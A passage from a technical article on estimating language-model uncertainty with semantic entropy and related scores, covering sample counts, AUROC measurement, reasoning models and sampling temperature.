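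Farquhar and colleagues say in their blog post that the new formula gave much better results, although it should have the same expected value as the old one. The expected values differ for an average over clusters, as the composer example shows, though their claim would be reasonable for an average over samples. We can't tell from the two Oxford papers how much of the improvement came from the formula, because the later paper also used newer models and fixed token-handling bugs.

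Aichberger and colleagues compared the two formulas more directly, applying both to ten samples per question from OPT models of four sizes. On CoQA and TriviaQA, the new formula raised the AUROC by 1.4 to 2.7 points. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC rose from 0.41–0.51, around chance, to 0.78–0.90. The TruthfulQA gain deserves some caution because the researchers judged correctness by word overlap, counting an answer as right only if its overlap with a true reference answer exceeded its overlap with a false one by at least 0.5.

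Their version also differs slightly from the one in the 2024 Oxford paper. They rescaled the probabilities outside the logarithm but not inside it, because this worked better in their tests. One possible reason is that it breaks the ties at zero. A single cluster then scores $-\ln P(C_1)$, which is higher when the model gave its answers a low probability.

The new formula still needs an estimate of each cluster's probability, which can come from counting the samples in the cluster or from adding up the model's own probabilities for the different wordings found in it. Aichberger and colleagues compared the two methods on an artificial model with four possible outputs, which had probabilities of 0.15, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45. These outputs formed two clusters with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. Over 200 runs, adding up probabilities was more biased than counting when there were few samples, but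 its variance fell much faster as N grew.

Both findings make sense for a model with only four possible outputs. The sum omits an output's probability until that output is sampled, but it is exact once all four have appeared, whereas counts keep fluctuating at any N. A real language model can phrase an answer in so many ways that the sample rarely includes them all. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) note in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* that the wordings seen so far give only a lower bound on a meaning's probability. Aichberger and colleagues recommend the sum only when the sampled outputs have a very high probability under the model, so it suits one-word answers better than full sentences.

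Repeated wordings can also distort the estimate. Suppose the model always uses the same word for each city, and every sample, including repeats, adds its probability to its cluster. Vienna then makes up 70% of the samples, and each of those adds 0.7 to the cluster, so Vienna's probability counts twice. With many samples, the estimate approaches 0.35 nats instead of 0.80. Counting each wording once avoids this.

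Software may not follow the published formulas. In LM-Polygraph, a library of uncertainty scores, *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy* offers a default "mean" option, which it attributes to Kuhn and colleagues, and a "direct" option, which it attributes to Aichberger and colleagues. The "mean" option averages over samples, so it doesn't have the flaw in the printed 2023 formula. If cluster shares serve as the probabilities, it gives exactly the discrete semantic entropy. The "direct" option also adds up over samples, although the published formula sums over clusters. For clusters of 7, 2 and 1, it returns 2.62 nats, above the maximum of 2.30 for ten samples. Anyone comparing published entropies should therefore check the code as well as the name of the method.

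### When clustering errors hide the bias

So far, every calculation for the composer has assumed perfect clustering. In practice, the clustering program sometimes separates answers that belong together, as it did with the exact date and the bare year of BSkyB's launch, and this raises the score. Suppose the model says "Vienna" with probability 0.5 and names a particular district of Vienna with probability 0.2. The district implies the city but not the reverse, so the program puts them in separate clusters. The entropy over the four resulting clusters is 1.22 nats.

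At N = 5 the average score is then 0.87, close to the true 0.80, because the extra cluster roughly cancels the downward bias. At N = 10 the average rises to 1.05, and with more samples it approaches 1.22. Extra samples remove the bias but not the clustering error, so here they make the estimate worse.

The opposite error, merging different answers, adds to the bias. Farquhar and colleagues found that their system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. If the program also merged Salzburg and Graz, the entropy in the composer example would be 0.61 even with unlimited samples. Comparing the score with one from a much larger sample won't reveal either kind of error if the same program clusters both samples. To find these errors, someone has to read some of the clusters, which Farquhar and colleagues strongly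 recommend before using the method in production.

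## How many samples it takes to flag wrong answers

An uncertainty score that is too low on average can still flag wrong answers if it is higher for them than for right ones. The number of samples needed, N, depends on the model, the questions and the method, so published results are only a rough guide. The surest way to choose N is to measure AUROC and calibration error at several values of N, on questions from the intended use.

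### Measuring the effect of N

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers. Generate one main answer to each, mark it right or wrong, and keep these marks fixed.
2. Generate a large pool of further answers to each question, for example 100, at the temperature that the finished system will use.
3. For each N of interest, draw N answers at random from every pool, cluster them and compute the scores. Then compute the AUROC over all the questions. Repeat with new draws and average the results.
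4. Use half of the questions to convert scores into probabilities of error, and measure the calibration error on the other half. Do this separately for each N, because the typical score changes with N.
5. Put intervals on both figures by resampling the questions as well as the answers.

Nearly all the computation goes into generating the answers, which needs to be done only once. Ciosek and colleagues spent more than a week generating theirs on an Nvidia A100 chip, then computed the scores in about 12 minutes on an ordinary processor.

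The pool has to be much larger than the largest N. Any two sets of eight answers from a pool of ten share at least six, so their scores will be similar even if eight fresh answers would have given a very different score. For the share of a single meaning with probability $p$, the variance between sets drawn without repetition from a pool of M answers is on average

$$p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{N}-\frac{1}{M}\right),$$

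whereas the variance between sets of fresh answers is $p(1-p)/N$. With N = 8 and M = 10, the apparent standard deviation is only 45% of the true one. At N = 10 it is zero, because the pool contains only one set of ten. With a pool of 100, the figure for N = 8 is 96%.

Ciosek and colleagues drew their sets with replacement, which mostly avoids this problem but can pick the same sample more than once. Repeats have little effect with their pools of 100, where ten draws include 9.6 different samples on average. With a pool of ten, ten draws would include only 6.5 on average, and the model would look more consistent than it is.

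The choice of test questions also adds error, which reported intervals often leave out. Ciosek and colleagues report intervals of exactly zero for methods that use only the main answer, so their intervals must reflect only the random choice of samples. For Llama 2 at N = 5, they range from ±0.004 to ±0.012. The error from having only 800 test questions is larger. If half of the main answers are wrong and the AUROC is 0.75, a standard approximation gives a standard error of 0.017, or an interval of about ±0.034.

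Comparisons between two values of N are more precise because both use the same questions. If the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference is about 0.008 with 800 questions. It would still take about 1,900 questions for a gain of 0.01 to equal two standard errors. Resampling the questions and recomputing the difference each time gives a confidence interval for the difference.

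Measuring calibration takes at least as many questions. Suppose 400 questions fall into ten equal bins and about 70% of the answers in each bin are right. Chance alone moves a bin's share of right answers by an average of 0.06, so even a perfectly calibrated score would show a calibration error of about 0.06.

Mistakes in marking the answers also make the curve look flatter. If 10% of the answers in each group really belong in the other, and the mistakes are unrelated to the score, the measured AUROC is 80% as far above 0.5 as the true one. A true value of 0.80 would be measured as 0.74, and a true gain of 0.02 as 0.016.

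### Short answers

Ciosek and colleagues tested three open models, Llama 2 Chat (7 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 Instruct (3 billion) and Mistral Small Instruct (24 billion). They took 1,000 questions from each of four datasets (NQ, SVAMP, SQuAD and TriviaQA) and generated 100 answers per question with each model, 1.2 million in total. They generated the samples at a temperature of 1 and the main answers at 0.1, and marked the main answers by their word overlap with the reference answers. They used 200 questions per dataset to fit their own estimator, which a later section covers, and the other 800 for testing.

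The table shows the AUROC of ordinary discrete semantic entropy for Llama 2.

| Dataset | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.652 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.749 |
| SVAMP | 0.748 | 0.810 | 0.849 | 0.888 |
| SQuAD | 0.654 | 0.710 | 0.756 | 0.778 |
| TriviaQA | 0.670 | 0.706 | 0.734 | 0.761 |
| Average | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.794 |

With one sample, the entropy is always zero, so the AUROC is 0.5. The third sample adds 0.052 to the average AUROC. The fourth and fifth add 0.017 each, and the next three add 0.009 each. Going from five samples to eight requires 60% more sampling and reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 23% to 21%.

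At N = 2, the AUROC has a simple interpretation. The two samples either agree or differ, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{d_{\text{wrong}} - d_{\text{right}}}{2},$$

where $d_{\text{wrong}}$ is how often the samples differ when the main answer is wrong, and $d_{\text{right}}$ is how often they differ when it is right. An AUROC of 0.670 on TriviaQA means that the samples differed 34 percentage points more often for wrong answers. On SVAMP, the gap was 50 points.

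The other two models also improved most between two samples and five. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.2's AUROC rose from 0.699 with two samples to 0.775 with five and 0.793 with nine. Mistral's rose from 0.638 to 0.688 and then to 0.704. On the other datasets, Mistral gained 0.023 to 0.029 between five samples and nine. These gains are smaller than the differences between datasets. With five samples, Mistral's AUROC was 0.866 on SVAMP and 0.688 on TriviaQA.

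Discrete semantic entropy with two samples can be worse at flagging wrong answers than the probability the model gave to its main answer, which requires no extra samples. For Mistral, two-sample entropy had an AUROC of 0.647 on NQ, 0.618 on SQuAD and 0.638 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.695, 0.698 and 0.672 for the main answer's probability. Entropy needed four or five samples to overtake that probability on all three datasets. For Llama 2, two samples were already better on all four datasets. When token probabilities are available, the main answer's probability is therefore a useful baseline to check before generating a second answer.

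Weighting the samples by their token probabilities didn't reduce the number needed. With Llama 2 at N = 2, the standard weighted formula scored within about 0.01 AUROC of the discrete one on every dataset. The weighted formula's AUROC also kept rising after five samples, from 0.725 at N = 5 to 0.745 at N = 10 on NQ, and from 0.752 to 0.776 on SQuAD.

This agrees with the first test of the question, in Kuhn and colleagues' 2023 paper. They found that semantic entropy improved more with extra samples than entropy over the raw strings did, and that its lead grew as they added more.

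In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found, by contrast, that AUROC stayed nearly flat as the number of samples rose from 5 to 25. They tested Llama 3.1 Instruct with 8 billion parameters on questions from NQ. The calibration error kept falling, but more slowly after about ten samples, which they cite as their reason for using ten in the rest of their work.

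The agreement score is one of several scores that measure confidence in the largest or most probable cluster of answers. Such a score can rank answers well at N = 5 samples and still be too high. If the model gives its most probable answer with probability 0.8, all the samples agree 33% of the time at N = 5, 11% at N = 10 and 0.4% at N = 25. The agreement score is 1.0 whenever all the samples agree, so with few samples many answers get an unjustified confidence of 100%. More samples correct this, but they can't make the model's probabilities match its accuracy. A system that only sends the most doubtful answers to a reviewer may therefore need fewer samples than one that shows users a percentage.

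### Long texts and images

About five samples also seem to be enough for long texts. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 500 requests for biographies and 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick and two Gemini 2.5 models. For each request, a model wrote one text to be checked and ten more for comparison.

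Their simplest method splits the first text into short factual claims. An entailment model then estimates, for each of the N comparison texts $y_j$, the probability that it supports claim $s$. The confidence in the claim is the average:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P(y_j \text{ entails } s).$$

Going from one comparison text to three raised the AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07. Beyond five, extra texts usually added less than 0.01.

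This method has two advantages over semantic entropy when N is small. Each comparison text either supports the claim to some degree or doesn't, so it makes no difference how many alternative answers the model might have given. The entailment probabilities also vary continuously, so two claims rarely tie.

Each comparison text can also be used to check every claim. A response contained about 25 claims, so with five comparison texts the method takes five generations, one call to split the response and 125 entailment checks. Bouchard and colleagues also tried turning each claim into a question and sampling answers to it, as Farquhar and colleagues did for their biographies. With one question per claim and six answers per question, that takes about 176 calls per response. It did worse on the biographies, with a best AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65, depending on the model, compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for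 the simpler method.

The comparison isn't quite fair to Farquhar and colleagues, who used broader claims and six questions for each. Bouchard and colleagues found that their own narrow claims often led to poor questions. For example, "Katherine Ryan was an actor" prompts a question about her profession, but she is also a comedian and a writer, so different answers can all be right.

Extra samples helped very little where a method barely worked. On the science and geography questions, one way of matching sentences between texts had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.50 across the five models, about the same as guessing, and adding texts had almost no effect. A flat curve of AUROC against the number of samples can therefore mean either that a method already has enough samples or that it doesn't detect errors at all. In the second case, the curve stays near 0.5.

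When Bouchard and colleagues used one of the better methods to remove the half of the claims with the lowest confidence from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. However, many of the removed claims were also correct.

Confidence intervals for long texts should come from resampling whole texts rather than single claims. Llama 4's biographies contained 7,972 objectively checkable claims, but claims in the same biography depend on the same ten comparison texts and often on the same misunderstanding. Treating all 7,972 as independent would make a gain of 0.01 look much more certain than it is.

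Models that answer questions about images can need even fewer samples with a suitable score. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, add up two signs of uncertainty:

$$V = \frac{1}{2N}\ln\det\left(\Phi\Phi^{\top} + \epsilon I\right) + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i).$$

Each row of the matrix $\Phi$ is the model's internal representation of one answer, scaled to length one. The determinant is larger when the rows point in different directions, so the first term measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The second term is high when the model gives its answers low probabilities $p_i$. The constant $\alpha$ balances the two terms, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite.

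On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, this score reached an AUROC of 0.85 with two samples and 0.87 with five. The best single-pass method reached 0.63. Two samples added about 0.3 seconds per question. These results are for LLaVA 1.5 with 13 billion parameters, which is old by now. The method needs access to the model's internal representations, so for commercial models Lau and colleagues run the answers through a small open model instead.

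### Why the studies disagree

| Study and score | Change in N | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ciosek and colleagues, discrete semantic entropy, Llama 2 | 2 to 5 | +0.086 |
| | 5 to 8 | +0.027 |
| Lamb and colleagues, cluster confidence | 5 to 25 | nearly none |
| Bouchard and colleagues, support for claims | 1 to 3 | +0.05 to +0.07 |
| | beyond 5 | usually under +0.01 |
| Lau and colleagues, UMPIRE on VQAv2 | 2 to 5 | +0.02 |

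In all the studies, the first few samples helped the most. After five samples, Ciosek and colleagues still found gains of two to three points, while the others found almost none.

Ties in the scores explain part of the difference. With few samples, discrete semantic entropy gives many answers the same score, and additional samples break these ties. UMPIRE and the claim method produce hardly any ties, so they perform better with few samples and have less to gain from more.

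The definition of an error probably matters too. Ciosek and colleagues keep the main answer fixed as N changes. Lamb and colleagues take the final answer from the cluster with the highest confidence, so extra samples can change the answer as well as the score. If a larger sample replaces a wrong answer with a right one, accuracy improves, but the AUROC calculation also loses an error that would have been easy to detect. AUROC can then stay flat even though the system has improved. Reporting accuracy next to AUROC at each N would show whether this happens.

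The models, prompts and temperatures also differed, and no study varied them one at a time. The gains that Ciosek and colleagues found are specific to ordinary semantic entropy with fixed main answers, which is the setup most people would start with. In that setup, eight or ten samples are somewhat better than five. Five or fewer are probably enough for a score with fewer ties.

### Why the ranking settles before the entropy

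Some pairs of a wrong answer and a right one are much easier to order than others. The table compares three questions that the model gets wrong with one that it gets right, for which it has two possible answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Each figure is the exact chance that the wrong answer gets the higher discrete semantic entropy, with ties counting as half.

| Model's answers to the question it gets wrong | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | Unlimited N |
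|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty equally likely answers | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Three answers: 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Two answers: 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average of the three | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

In the first row, five samples almost always give the right order. One question's estimated entropy averages 1.55 nats, far below its true value of 3.91, but this doesn't affect the ranking because the other question's score can't exceed 0.67 nats with five samples.

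In the second row, the true entropies are closer (0.80 and 0.33 nats), so chance reverses the order more often and the tenth sample still helps. Lau and colleagues prove a general version of this for their score. If two questions have expected scores that differ by $\Delta$, the chance of ranking them wrongly falls exponentially with $N\Delta^2$. Halving the gap therefore requires about four times as many samples for the same reliability. The error in the score itself shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

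If a dataset has many clear cases and few close ones, its curve will rise steeply and then flatten. The slow gains that remain come from the close cases, some of which would need hundreds of samples.

In the third row, by contrast, more samples make the ranking worse. The model is almost certain of its wrong answer and somewhat less certain of its right one, so exact entropies would always rank the two in the wrong order. With two samples, both estimated entropies are usually zero, and the tie counts as half right. More samples break the tie by giving the right answer the higher entropy.

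This explains how a curve can stay flat while each score becomes more accurate. In an equal mix of the three pairs, the AUROC is 0.71 at both N = 5 and N = 10, because the gain in the second row almost cancels the loss in the third. With unlimited samples, it falls to 0.67. Real datasets contain many more kinds of pairs, and the curves from Ciosek and colleagues mostly rise up to ten samples. But the AUROC need not increase with N, and its limit is the AUROC of the true entropy, which may be well below 1.

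### Errors that more samples can't catch

The limit depends mainly on how often the model is certain and wrong. Suppose that a share $r$ of the wrong answers and a share $q$ of the right ones have an entropy of zero. Even if every other wrong answer scored higher than every right one, the AUROC could be at most

$$1 - r\left(1-\frac{q}{2}\right).$$

A wrong answer with zero entropy ties with the right answers that also score zero and ranks below the rest of them. If 30% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones score zero, the AUROC can't exceed 0.79.

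In the tests by Kuhn and colleagues on CoQA, at least 23% of the wrongly answered questions had a single cluster at N = 10, which gave them a discrete semantic entropy of zero. The measure's AUROC therefore couldn't have been above 0.885, and it could have reached 0.885 only if all the right answers had scored zero too.

Drawing more samples would split some of those single clusters, but it would also split some clusters of right answers. If the model gives one answer with probability 0.98, ten samples all agree 82% of the time and a hundred samples all agree 13% of the time, whether that answer is right or wrong. The larger sample usually reveals a rare alternative answer, but this helps to detect errors only if such alternatives are more common when the model is wrong.

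Lau and colleagues describe the same limitation for UMPIRE. An answer that the model repeats with high probability scores low on both of UMPIRE's terms, even if the answer is wrong. Their proof doesn't help in this case because it assumes that wrong answers have higher expected scores than right ones.

In the tests by Tan and colleagues, errors of this kind made up a larger share of mistakes in larger models than in smaller ones. If that trend continues in newer models, the best achievable AUROC will fall even as the models make fewer mistakes, and drawing more samples will help less.

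A user can estimate how serious the problem is for a given task by counting the wrong main answers whose pools, from the measuring procedure, contain only answers that mean the same thing. If all 100 answers in a pool agree, the combined probability of all other answers is probably below 3%, since at 3% at least one of them would have appeared in 95% of such pools. If a quarter of the errors are of this kind, the user would do better to spend the remaining budget on a different check, such as comparing the answers with a reference document or a second model. A second model that learned from similar data may share the misconception, so it needs testing on the same questions.

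## Sample counts for reasoning models

Almost all the results so far come from models that answer directly. A reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought, in which it may try several solutions and discard all but one. Asked where a composer was born, an ordinary model might answer Vienna in seven of ten samples and Salzburg in three. A reasoning model might consider both cities in every chain and settle on Vienna each time. Its ten answers would agree, and only the chains would show that Salzburg was a serious alternative.

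Del and colleagues give two more reasons why results for ordinary models may not carry over. A model that states its confidence after a long chain of reasoning has more to base it on, which may change how much stated confidence and agreement between samples overlap. Developers also train reasoning models largely on mathematics, by rewarding answers that a program can check, so the scores may behave differently in other subjects. Each extra sample requires another long chain, so unnecessary samples use far more computation than they do with an ordinary model.

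### Three scores on seventeen tasks

Del and colleagues tested three open models: gpt-oss-20b at its high reasoning setting, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model trained on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They used 17 tasks: three in mathematics, eight in other STEM subjects, which here include health and economics, and six in the humanities, which here include law, business and psychology. All the tasks were multiple choice except GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and AIME, an American mathematics competition, which require numerical answers.

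Each model answered every question ten times, using up to 60,000 tokens per answer, and ended each answer with a confidence from 1 to 100. The researchers then computed three scores from random subsets of the ten. They were the agreement score A, the stated confidence V averaged over the samples that gave the majority answer, and a weighted average of the two:

$$S = \lambda A + (1-\lambda)V, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

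The table shows the AUROC, averaged over models and tasks.

| Score | N | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| | 5 | 0.797 | 0.779 | 0.723 |
| | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combination | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
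| | 5 | 0.868 | 0.815 | 0.764 |
| | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Outside mathematics, the confidence stated in a single sample ranks answers about as well as the agreement among five samples. Combining the two scores with two samples beats either score alone with eight samples in all three averages and on 14 of the 17 tasks. On the other three tasks (AIME, law and the science questions of GPQA Diamond), the combination falls short by at most 0.014.

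Going from two samples to eight adds 0.042 to the combination's AUROC in mathematics and about 0.02 elsewhere. In STEM, it reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 19.8% to 18.0%. With 10,000-token chains at $10 per million tokens, the extra samples raise the cost per question from 20 cents to 80.

The extra samples also improve accuracy. With eight samples, the majority answer is right about two percentage points more often than a single answer in each domain, and on AIME accuracy rises from 81% to 87%. Two samples don't improve accuracy, because when they differ there is no majority, and Del and colleagues pick one at random. A system that already takes a majority vote over eight samples can get the agreement score with almost no extra computation.

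The mathematics figures need some caution because the average weights AIME's 60 problems as heavily as the largest task's 1,351 questions. With eight samples, gpt-oss-20b got about 98% of the AIME problems right, so its AUROC there depends on roughly one wrong answer. Without AIME, the gain from one stated confidence to the two-sample combination is 0.079 in mathematics instead of 0.129. The gain in the other two domains is 0.064, so most of mathematics' apparent advantage comes from the AIME problems.

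### Why the second sample helps so much

With two samples, the agreement score can only be 1 or 0.5, so many questions tie. Stated confidence can break these ties. The table shows four invented questions.

| Question | Answer | Agreement | Stated confidence | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| 2 | right | 1 | 0.80 | 0.900 |
| 3 | wrong | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.700 |

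Agreement ranks both right answers above question 4 but ties them with question 3, for an AUROC of 0.75. Stated confidence also reaches 0.75, because it orders every pair correctly except questions 2 and 4. The combination orders all four pairs correctly, because stated confidence separates question 3 from the right answers and agreement moves question 4 to the bottom.

The combination can't detect a wrong answer that the model repeats with high confidence. If the stated confidence for question 3 were 0.98, the combination would rank it first, and the AUROC would drop to 0.5.

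Larger samples produce fewer ties, so stated confidence adds less. In STEM, combining it with agreement raises AUROC by 0.136 at N = 2 and by 0.065 at N = 8. The gain at N = 8 is still substantial, which suggests stated confidence does more than break ties.

Del and colleagues also found that the rank correlation between the two scores rises with N and is lowest in mathematics, where combining the scores helps most. They conclude that the scores capture different information when N is small and converge as N grows. A simpler possible explanation is that both scores are noisy when N is small, and noise weakens the correlation between any two measurements.

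Del and colleagues varied the weight λ from 0 (only stated confidence) to 1 (only agreement), and the AUROC stayed nearly constant except close to the two ends. At N = 2, the formula explains much of this. Two samples that agree add λ/2 more to the score than two that differ. If all the stated confidences lie within 0.2 of each other, any λ between 0.29 and 1 ranks every unanimous answer above every split one and uses stated confidence to order the answers within each group, so λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.9 give the same ranking. Equal weights are therefore a safe choice, and users don't need questions with known answers to tune them.

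### Where agreement does better than stated confidence

Del and colleagues write that agreement doesn't overtake stated confidence at any N up to 8. This is true of the three domain averages, but their results for single tasks include four exceptions at N = 8.

| Task | Agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.900 | 0.817 |
| Law | 0.668 | 0.594 |
| Physics | 0.794 | 0.786 |
| Engineering | 0.835 | 0.830 |

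The differences in physics and engineering are small enough to be chance. The difference in law is more convincing because all three models show it, and it appears with just two samples. The models answered only about half of the law questions correctly, and their stated confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. On AIME, agreement did better for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3, but stated confidence did better for DeepSeek-R1-8B (0.952 against 0.897).

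The gap between agreement and stated confidence was also still narrowing at N = 8. From five samples to eight, agreement gained 0.020 to 0.033 in the three domains, while stated confidence gained 0.003 to 0.017. The remaining gaps were only 0.013 to 0.028, so agreement might well surpass stated confidence at a somewhat larger N. Pools of ten answers are too small to test this, and they make the reported intervals at N = 8 too narrow.

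On GSM8K, by contrast, more samples barely helped Qwen3's agreement score, whose AUROC rose from 0.570 with two samples to 0.597 with eight. The model got 96% of these problems right. If nearly all of its right answers were unanimous, roughly four in five of its wrong ones were too. A mistaken answer key could also cause this pattern by marking unanimous correct answers as wrong. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.777, and combining it with agreement raised the AUROC only to 0.780.

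### Longer chains, more chains or a better prompt

Del and colleagues adjusted the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b to compare long and short reasoning chains at the same total number of tokens, using questions on mathematics, physics and psychology. Agreement between samples was a markedly weaker uncertainty estimate with long chains than with short ones. Stated confidence remained a strong estimate with long chains and kept improving with more samples.

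Part of the explanation is that 20,000 tokens allow two chains of 10,000 tokens or twenty of 1,000. The model makes different mistakes in the two settings, and long reasoning probably corrects some of the errors that checking agreement between chains would have caught. The result therefore doesn't mean that short chains make a better system, and a user who compares the settings should look at accuracy as well as AUROC.

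Improving the prompt takes much less compute than drawing another sample. Del and colleagues compared six ways of prompting a model to state its confidence. In three, the model gave its confidence along with the answer, and in the other three, it judged the finished chain of thought in a second pass. The instructions asked the model to give a plain number, check the reasoning, or look for signs of certainty and doubt.

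In mathematics, the AUROC of the six methods ranged from 0.676 to 0.738. The plain request, with no second pass, reached 0.732, while the instruction to reflect on certainty, which the main experiments used, reached only 0.694. A plainer prompt would therefore probably have narrowed the combination's lead over a single stated confidence. The choice of method mattered less in the other domains, where five of the six were within 0.02 of each other.

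The best result in mathematics with one sample, 0.738, came from a second pass that checked the reasoning. Such a pass can use as many tokens as another sample. Drawing a second sample instead and combining the two scores gave 0.842 on the same three tasks, so a second sample is the better use of the tokens.

### Free-form answers

Agreement between samples could be more useful on free-form questions than on multiple choice, because two wrong free-form answers rarely match by chance, while two random guesses among four options agree a quarter of the time. Ding's 50-sample tests of the GPT-4.1 models, which are not reasoning models, are consistent with this. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.31 to 0.59, depending on the model and prompt. On GPQA, which has four options, it was 0.20 to 0.38. Format isn't the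 only influence, though, since agreement did poorly in Del and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, which also requires a number.

Ding also measured the effect of step-by-step reasoning on an ordinary model. On GPQA, it lowered gpt-4.1-mini's calibration error from 0.30 to 0.22. Among answers with an agreement of at least 0.8, the error rate fell from 39% to 28%. The correlation with correctness rose from 0.26 to 0.38 on GPQA, a borderline result, and hardly changed on AIME.

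In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested free-form answers more broadly, but on small models. They prompted Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models of 1 to 4 billion parameters either to answer directly or to reason first, and compared sampling-based methods with methods that need only one answer. Reasoning improved ranking measures by an average of 16% for the sampling-based methods and 10% for the single-answer methods. But on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, reasoning made the uncertainty scores slightly worse overall.

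Some of these gains are weak evidence that reasoning improves uncertainty estimates. On GSM8K, reasoning raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.46 to 0.74 for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. But without reasoning, the model got almost every problem wrong, so there were hardly any right answers to rank against the wrong ones.

The results with reasoning also show limits to the two-sample recipe. The table compares the AUROC of stated confidence, the number of meaning clusters, and BSDetector, an older method that combines agreement between samples with the model's assessment of its own answer.

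| Model | Dataset | Stated confidence | Number of clusters | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| | GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| | GSM8K | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | TriviaQA | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| | GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Stated confidence did much worse than counting clusters in every row, the reverse of the domain averages that Del and colleagues report. The combined method was the best of the three on arithmetic, but it did much worse than counting clusters on trivia, so adding a poor signal to a good one can make the estimate worse. Before combining the scores, users should check on questions with known answers that stated confidence ranks their model's answers well. Ou and colleagues didn't vary N, so their results can't show whether free-form answers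 need more samples.

For the smaller Qwen3 model on GSM8K, counting clusters also did better than semantic entropy (0.87 against 0.74). Ou and colleagues suggest that long reasoning makes token probabilities noisier, so the discrete version of semantic entropy may be safer for reasoning models.

### Larger models and calibration

There is much less evidence on larger reasoning models, and it concerns calibration rather than the number of samples. *ConfidenceBench* tested GPT-5 at three effort settings, with three runs each. The calibration error of its stated confidence was 0.078 at low effort, 0.067 at the standard setting and 0.076 at high effort. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so more effort didn't clearly improve calibration.

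Averaging more samples doesn't necessarily make stated confidence accurate either. If a model states about 95% confidence on questions that it gets right 70% of the time, the average over eight samples is still about 95%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages stated confidence as Del and colleagues do, but calls the result self-consistency. It uses four samples per question, or 32 on AIME. CalibSFT, the paper's fine-tuning method, reduced the calibration error of this average from 0.18 to 0.10 on questions similar to the training data and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other questions. Even after this training, the average can be too inaccurate to show to users as a percentage.

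## Choosing the sampling temperature

The temperature affects how often the N samples disagree, and therefore how many are needed. In this simplified example, it applies directly to the probabilities of whole answers. The model from the earlier example gives Vienna, Salzburg and Graz probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 as a composer's birthplace. At temperature T, each probability $p$ becomes $p^{1/T}$, rescaled so that the three add up to one.

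| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the three cities | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.52, 0.28, 0.20 |
| Entropy with unlimited samples (nats) | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| Chance that five samples all say Vienna | 62% | 17% | 4% |
| Chance that five samples miss Graz | 91% | 59% | 33% |
| Chance of ranking two questions correctly | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

A user would need about 18 samples at T = 0.5 to have the same chance of seeing a second city as with five samples at T = 1. A low temperature can therefore waste most of the samples on copies of one answer.

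A high temperature makes samples disagree more often even on questions the model usually answers correctly, as the last row illustrates. Suppose Vienna is wrong, and the model answers a second question correctly with probability 0.98 at T = 1. The row gives the chance that the discrete semantic entropy estimated from five samples is higher for the composer question than for the second, with ties counting as half. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes the samples for the composer question more varied, but it also makes those for the second question disagree 49% of the time instead of 10%. The two effects cancel out here, but at T = 4 the chance of a correct ranking falls to 0.85.

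### Tokens and meanings

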